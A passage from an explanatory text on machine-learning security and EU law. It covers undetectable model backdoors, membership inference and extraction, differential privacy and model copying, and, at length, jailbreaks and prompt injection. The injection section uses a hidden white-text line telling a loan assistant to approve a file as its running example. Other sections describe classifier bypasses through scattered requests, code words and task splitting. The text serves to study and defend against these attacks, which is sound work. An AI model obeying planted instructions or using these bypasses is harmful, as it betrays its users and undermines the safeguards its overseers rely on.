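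In one construction, which works for any model, the supplier adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, though anyone can verify it. A bank that can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model misbehaves. But if the bank can read the model's parameters, it may discover the added component.

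The other construction withstands even full inspection, but it covers only certain networks with one hidden layer of random features. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To tell the resulting model from an untampered one, the bank would have to solve a problem such as Continuous Learning With Errors, which is believed to be intractable because it is linked to hard lattice problems that underlie much new encryption. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that no statistical defence can detect the tampering unless this assumption of intractability is false.

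The theorem does not show that every model can hide a useful backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that in the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key gives the supplier no real advantage. Their own construction, which works for deep networks, does give the supplier an advantage. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the tampered model from an untampered one. But the network's first layer must consist of random numbers that stay fixed during training, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is not the usual kind of adversarial example.

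*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability as requiring only that a tampered model look like one from a chosen set of clean models. These need not be the models that ordinary training produces, so an auditor who knows what to expect from ordinary training might still notice something.

These constructions all need a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider who can only supply labelled examples is in a weaker position. If training can learn the rule for recognising triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by supplying examples. The proof assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which are difficult to obtain in practice.

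### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. A simplified version works for the credit formula. To score the applicant with d = 0.35, one missed payment and four years in the job, the bank does not submit this application. It invents two ordinary ones whose figures average out to the applicant's, for example:

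- d = 0.25, no missed payments, two years in the job: z = −2.2
- d = 0.45, two missed payments, six years in the job: z = −0.2

The average is −1.2, the applicant's correct score. A trigger hidden in the applicant's own form never reaches the model. The bank repeats this with other random pairs, so a few corrupted answers do not change the result. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, queries the model only near the original input, where a dishonest supplier could have corrupted every answer.

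The averaging works because the formula for z is linear. The 2024 proofs cover relationships that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The researchers also show that no such method can work for every kind of data. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for tumour images or language, the areas where companies most need to buy models from others.

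An alternative is verified training, in which the supplier proves that it ran the agreed algorithm and the bank provides the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022, but noted that it suits a supplier who contributes only computing power. It is much harder when the bank also relies on the supplier to design the training.

### What a model reveals about its training data

Microsoft's scanner works because models memorise some of their training data, which can also expose private data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If all the training records came from patients at an HIV clinic, confirming that the record was used reveals the person's diagnosis.

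Membership inference attacks work because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a strong version in 2022, in which the attacker trains many similar models, half with a given record and half without it, and checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles more. They argued that researchers should report how many training records an attack identifies at a very low rate of false alarms. An attack that is barely better than guessing on average may still identify a few people with near certainty, often those with unusual records.

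Membership inference, which tests whether a given passage was in the training data, is harder on large language models because they see most passages only once or a few times among billions. Jamie Hayes and colleagues found in 2025 that strong attacks can work on these models, but that the area under the curve stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Extraction goes further and recovers the training text itself. In 2021 Carlini and others selected 1,800 outputs of GPT-2, an early language model, as likely to be memorised, and found that 604 were verbatim training text, including names and phone numbers. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues obtained over 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200, although the model rarely produced such text in normal use. The training that made it a well-behaved assistant had hidden the memorised text without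 deleting it. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model. Copies and excerpts of the novel are all over the web, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model memorises a record that appears only once in its training data.

### A mathematical limit on leaks

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

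P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

The definition of differential privacy limits the success of membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for a given record. If the record was not in the training data, the probability that training produces a model in S is the false alarm rate, say 1 per cent. If the record was in the data, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this probability is at most e × 1 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent. The attacker therefore identifies at most about 2.7 per cent of members, regardless of method or computing power.

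With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same calculation gives a limit far above 100 per cent. Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" gives a second limit of 99.97 per cent. The formal definition therefore guarantees almost no protection at this setting, although known attacks usually succeed much less often than this limit allows.

In the common training method, the computer calculates each record's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum before adjusting the parameters. This method reduces accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues reached 81.4 per cent with ε = 8 on the ten-class photographs used in the earlier robustness tests, while ordinary networks get about 95 per cent or more. They reached 83.8 per cent on ImageNet with ε = 0.5, but they started from a network already trained on a huge separate image collection, which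 the privacy guarantee did not cover.

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that the loss of accuracy also tends to be greater for groups with few training examples. Their records have unusual gradients, which the method shrinks most and the noise obscures most easily. A bank that protected its records this way might therefore get worse estimates for its few self-employed customers.

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is probably the largest public test of differential privacy on a language model. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with ε = 2. It found no memorised passages in its tests and judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so if a person's details appear in ten passages, ε for that person is effectively 20.

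Differential privacy is a poor defence against data poisoning because its guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of false records grows. One record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but for k records the limit rises to e^(kε). With 250 poisoned documents and ε = 1, the limit is e^250, which is too large to guarantee any protection.

### When a model counts as anonymous

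EU data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view that December. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case whether it is.

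Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document its safeguards and its tests against known attacks, including membership inference and extraction. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, an authority may find a breach of the duty of accountability.

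The Board gives no number for "insignificant". A small ε would be strong evidence, since the differential privacy guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer with ε = 8 or no guarantee has to rely on tests, and a better attack can invalidate the results after the model is on the market. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, it can't recall them.

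### Copying a model, and the risk in explaining it

Differential privacy protects people's records but not the model. A competitor who wants to copy the bank's credit formula can send it four invented applications. The first has zero for every input, and each of the others sets one input to 1. From each reply p, the competitor calculates z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives −3, 1, −2.2 and −3.1. The first value is the formula's constant, and the differences from it, 4, 0.8 and −0.1, are the remaining parameters. If the website rounds p to whole percentages, the estimate of the last parameter is −0.23 instead of −0.1, but an application with 20 years in the job improves it to −0.08.

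Copying a neural network takes many more queries, and the copy is usually only approximate. Still, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models in 2024 for less than $20. Competitors can also train their own model on another model's answers without recovering its parameters. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Query limits and account checks slow such copying, but copiers need the same answers that the service provides to paying customers.

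Explanations make a model easier to copy. If the bank tells the refused applicant that debts added 1.4 to the score z, the missed payment added 0.8 and the years in the job added −0.4, the applicant can work out the whole formula from that one decision. Dividing these contributions by the applicant's own figures gives the weights 4, 0.8 and −0.1, and subtracting the sum of the contributions from the score of −1.2 gives the constant −3. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations based on gradients greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy simple neural networks. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found in 2021 that some explanations help an attacker infer who was in the training data. Explanations that show similar past cases disclose those people's records directly.

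Explaining as little as possible about a model is a weak defence against attackers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recall the principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated for military codes in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They concede that hiding a design can slow attackers down. Relying on secrecy is dangerous, however, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw, while outsiders who might have reported it cannot inspect the design.

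The principle applies only partly to machine learning models. In encryption, only a short key has to stay secret, and the owner can replace it after a leak. A model's parameters are themselves the valuable secret. They may contain personal data, and replacing them requires retraining the model. A provider can publish its defences and test results without publishing the parameters, and can give auditors full access under a duty of confidentiality.

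People who receive a decision need less information than an auditor does. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of their own case, so the bank does not have to provide unlimited explanations for invented applicants. Limiting explanations in this way gives a large neural network some protection. But a broker can work out a formula as small as the bank's from one client's explanation letter, so the bank should assume that brokers know the formula and should verify the facts that applicants give.

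## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model. It reads and summarises applicants' documents and enters the figures in the loan file. One applicant adds a line of white type on a white background to an employer's letter, telling the assistant to mark the file as approved. The loan officer can't see the line, but the model reads it with the rest of the letter. Unlike someone who poisons training data, the applicant only has to send in a document.

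A language model receives one sequence of tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the officer's request and the applicant's letter. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to treat the parts differently. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples in which the right answer is to decline. This makes refusals likely in similar situations, but no line of code checks the request against a rule, so a request that differs enough from the examples may get an answer.

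Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

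In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) notes that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files.

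A successful injection makes a chatbot without tools produce a bad answer, but if the assistant can read private email and send messages, the attacker can have it forward the user's correspondence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises it. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the assistant's tools allow.

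### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training works well on plain requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages. Its responses were harmless 94.67 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 99.53 per cent of the time on the company's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The grading was strict, and many of the responses graded harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details. The model also received harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and it refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34 per cent on the chat site.

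These figures are weak evidence of how a model handles a person who keeps trying after a refusal. Some developers therefore also train models on examples of attacks. Among these defences, Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks and Meta SecAlign to stop prompt injections. Meta SecAlign let through only 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard test. But when Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each defence, 96 per cent succeeded against Meta SecAlign and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

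### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tried to break twelve published defences, including these two. In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and revises the best candidates. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but more than 90 per cent of the new attacks succeeded against most of the twelve.

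Spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, were among the weakest protections. Both need almost no extra computation. They let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of known attacks, but over 95 per cent of adaptive attacks. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the model had to complete before the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

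Separate detectors, which scan text for signs of an attack, did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. The successful attacks often looked like routine office policy. A detector that sees only the text cannot verify whether the company has such a policy, and blocking all such text would also block many genuine documents. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

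MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task in the second run. If the model still tries to take the same actions, the instruction presumably came from the untrusted material. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know about this design and 95 per cent when the attacker did, because the attacker could then write text that had no effect in the second run.

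The researchers made attacks easier by setting no limit on their computing budget and by letting the search program see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not get. They tested whether each defence could be broken but did not establish how much that would cost a criminal. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants 100 per cent, but the human figure counts a case as broken if any one participant broke it.

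### Classifiers around the model

The twelve safeguards did not include those that Anthropic places around its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates many training examples from it. One classifier, trained on these examples, checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased the computation required by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

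Attackers got around a later implementation by scattering a request through harmless-looking material or by having the model answer in code words, which the output classifier could not interpret because it was not given the question. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack of this type and 49 per cent under another. The difference worried the researchers because other attackers might find a trick that reduces accuracy even less.

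They replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. To save computing power, they then put a cheaper check in front of it. The cheapest is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, the classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

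z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious break in the table if it got the model to answer more than five of these questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
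|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are beyond doubt, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

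A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 refusals in a million requests. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. A low rate is easier to achieve because few people have an innocent reason to ask about nerve agents in detail.

Filters do more harm to legitimate work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026 with a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure covers only the technique that Anthropic already knew about. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with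 different safeguards. According to the post, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

### What filters cannot catch

The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write attacks on known software flaws. It never obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But Anthropic reports that in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that its policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a feature works. In four of these sessions, they got a working attack by having a weaker model supply the harmful steps.

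David Glukhov and colleagues described the general form of this problem in 2023. A filter that checks each exchange separately will miss a forbidden answer that a user assembles from permitted ones. To prevent this, it would have to refuse the permitted pieces too, or track everything a user asks across accounts and other companies' models.

A prompt filter is practical only if it takes much less computation than the model it protects. In 2025 Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered an attacker who encodes a harmful request in a mathematical puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. They proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can distinguish such requests from harmless ones. They also identified a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

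The theorem shows that such models exist, but today's chatbots may not be among them, and attacks on real products have so far used much simpler methods. The theorem is also limited to filters outside the model. A probe that reads the model's internal calculations can use their results, so the proof does not settle whether probes can do better than filters.

### Current results for prompt injection

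Anthropic published unusually detailed figures for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, followed in November. The probes in the table check external material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, the protected version also has a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Test | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
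| Fixed set of 1,804 known attacks, one try | 0.1% | not reported |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

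The measured attack success rate for the same model is thus 0.1 or 57 per cent, depending on the test. The security firm Gray Swan trained the attackers for the coding test on the same scenarios used in the test and allowed them 200 tries at each, which few real attackers could match. The zero success rate for web browsing comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Even for such attacks, finding no successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7 per cent of scenarios.

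The safeguards against misuse also interfered with this test. When Fable 5.1's cyber classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger coding test. Attacks succeeded only when the older model answered, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks, because the classifier may have diverted the requests with the most aggressive injections.

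On the fixed set, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models are not always safer. The Norwegian research institute Simula found that Mythos 5 was less effective at blocking prompt injections than its predecessor and that Anthropic had reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula found similar regressions reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

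### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 20,000.

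Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. The gap probably arises because attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. For a later Anthropic model, VentureBeat reports a rise from 17.8 per cent at the first attempt to 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards switched on.

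David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, and a defender may notice 200 attempts. But an attacker can refine the injection on a private copy of a commercial product and send the victim only the finished version. Attackers who don't care whom they hit don't need a second attempt, because an email that works 1 per cent of the time compromises about ten of every thousand assistants that read it.

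### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

If some injections will always get through, the designer can still limit what they achieve. David C relays the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The loan applicant has no right to approve loans, so an assistant that has just read the applicant's letter should have no access to the approval function.

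CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces a finer version of this idea with ordinary software. Suppose the loan officer asks the assistant to copy the salary from the employer's letter into the loan file:

1. A planning model sees the officer's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, extract the monthly salary, enter it in the salary field.
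2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the salary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records that this figure came from the applicant's letter.
4. Before every action, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, data from an applicant may go into the salary field but not into an email to an outside address.

The hidden line cannot add an approval step, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the letter. The wording of the line makes no difference, so the designer does not need to anticipate the attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to teams of agents and finds it much more secure than marking the text, with a "comparatively modest" loss of utility.

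Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" don't fit the design, because nobody can write the plan before reading the email. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the loss in completed tasks should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. How much work the system wrongly blocks depends mostly on the policies, which somebody has to write for each tool. If they are too strict, the officer has to approve so many actions by hand that he or she starts approving them without thinking.

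CaMeL's guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the truth of what it reads. The hidden line can still make the second model return a false salary, which the interpreter will enter where the policy allows. The applicant could achieve the same result by writing a false salary in the letter, and in both cases the bank has to check with the employer.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and he warns customers against any product that claims to stop it. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that an outsider can always trick into misusing its privileges. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

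The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By contrast, it says, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. However, Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and its stronger coding attacker later succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with probes switched on.

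None of this is a proof, because the NCSC's argument concerns current language models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart internally. CaMeL also shows that a system can have firm guarantees even when the models inside it have none. But no such guarantee is available for an assistant that must read arbitrary text and decide freely what to do next.

### "Adequate" and "resilient" for language models

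Article 55 of the AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. This appears to cover jailbreaks as well as theft of the model, since recital 115 mentions "circumvention of safety measures", which describes a jailbreak. An adequate level cannot mean resistance to every jailbreak, because no provider could meet that standard.

A workable reading of adequate protection would consider how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they add to attackers' existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. On this view, protection is inadequate if an amateur can find a method in an afternoon that works for every question about weapons. It may be adequate if experts need weeks to find a method that the provider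 can detect and block soon afterwards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds some detail, but authorities will also need to test models' protection themselves. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of July 2026, the European Commission promises more capacity to evaluate models before they reach the European market.

Article 15(5), which applies to high-risk systems such as the bank's loan assistant, fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. It requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs, and the applicant with the hidden line is clearly such a party. The loan officer is an authorised user, so an officer who jailbreaks the assistant may fall outside the paragraph, though the provider must still consider foreseeable misuse under Article 9. The paragraph's list of attacks does not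 name prompt injection, but it includes inputs designed to make a model err, such as the hidden line.

Because the duty applies to the whole system, the bank's provider can meet much of it without a more robust model. An assistant that can approve loans after reading applicants' letters would be hard to justify, since a published design prevents this and so would a simple restriction on its permissions. If the assistant can only fill in a salary field that somebody then checks, the residual risk may well be acceptable. The NCSC's advice to avoid language models where the residual risk is intolerable leads to the same conclusion as Article 9, which requires a provider to judge that risk acceptable.

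The provider must also declare the system's level of cybersecurity in the instructions for use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that providers set and justify a threshold for resistance to injections and jailbreaks, and automatically run a suite of attacks before each release to check that the system meets it. Having to justify the threshold would expose an arbitrary choice to criticism, but if the suite consists of known attacks, the result has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues demonstrated. A useful declaration would state the threat model, how many attempts the attackers had, and which safeguards were switched on.

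The declared figure can also become outdated even if the bank's provider changes nothing. If the supplier of the underlying model adjusts a classifier so that more requests go to an older model, the assistant's resistance to injection changes immediately. The provider would need to know about such changes in advance, or repeat its tests often enough to notice them.

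## Legal duties to explain, and models simple enough to meet them

EU law entitles a bank, its loan officer and a refused applicant to different information about a credit score. The applicant may be able to request information under either the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Who | What they can expect | Condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as a bank that buys a system | Output it can interpret, and instructions for use (AI Act, Article 13) | The system is high-risk | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
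| Overseer, such as the loan officer | A system whose limits he or she can understand and whose output he or she can reject (Article 14) | The system is high-risk | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Refused applicant | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements (Article 86) | The bank based the decision on a listed high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | 2 August 2026, on paper |
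| Refused applicant | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" (GDPR, Article 15) | The decision was solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |

Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes after considering the score. The GDPR right normally does not, because those decisions are not solely automated. But Article 86 may be of little use before December 2027, when the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk take effect. Refused applicants therefore depend on the GDPR for now, and two court rulings show what it requires.

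### Two rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) ruled that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

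If SCHUFA's scoring did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, even though it knows how the score was calculated. The lender would not owe one either, because it generally does not have that information. The ruling also means that such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court had serious doubts that Germany's law on scoring provided an exception, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

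The CJEU's ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so it may not cover a bank that often lends to people with low scores. It also may not cover a bank that builds its own model and has an officer sign each decision, since that bank already holds the information that OQ's lender lacked.

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of its assessment. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data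 receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must meet this duty even if its model is complicated.

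The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the applicant with a 23 per cent risk of default, the bank could write that it would have approved the loan if debts had taken 30 per cent of income instead of 35, or if there had been no missed payment. A bank can work this out by running altered applications through any model, even one that nobody understands, so the ruling does not force companies to use simple models.

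It does require the explanation to be true, but CK had little means of checking that. As Shen, Tao and colleagues write in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), "A requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection." To address this, the CJEU requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. CK may still never see the formula, but Dun & Bradstreet cannot make that decision alone.

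### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the rewrite could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. EDRi feared that automated decisions would become the default in employment and credit.

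The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite. A second restored part of it in April 2026. The explanatory note, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says that the text keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception even if its loan officers could assess applications themselves.

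EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Article 22 therefore still stands as the CJEU interpreted it.

The Commission also wants to let companies refuse data access requests they consider abusive. This part of the package could matter just as much to people who are refused loans, because they obtain their explanation through such a request. The Council's first compromise allowed refusal only where a company can demonstrate abusive intent, and EDRi wants the law to say that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory.

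### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less detail but covers more decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must include the reasons or instructions for obtaining them.

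A lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. But according to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason. A European applicant has to ask for an explanation, but should then learn how the bank used the data.

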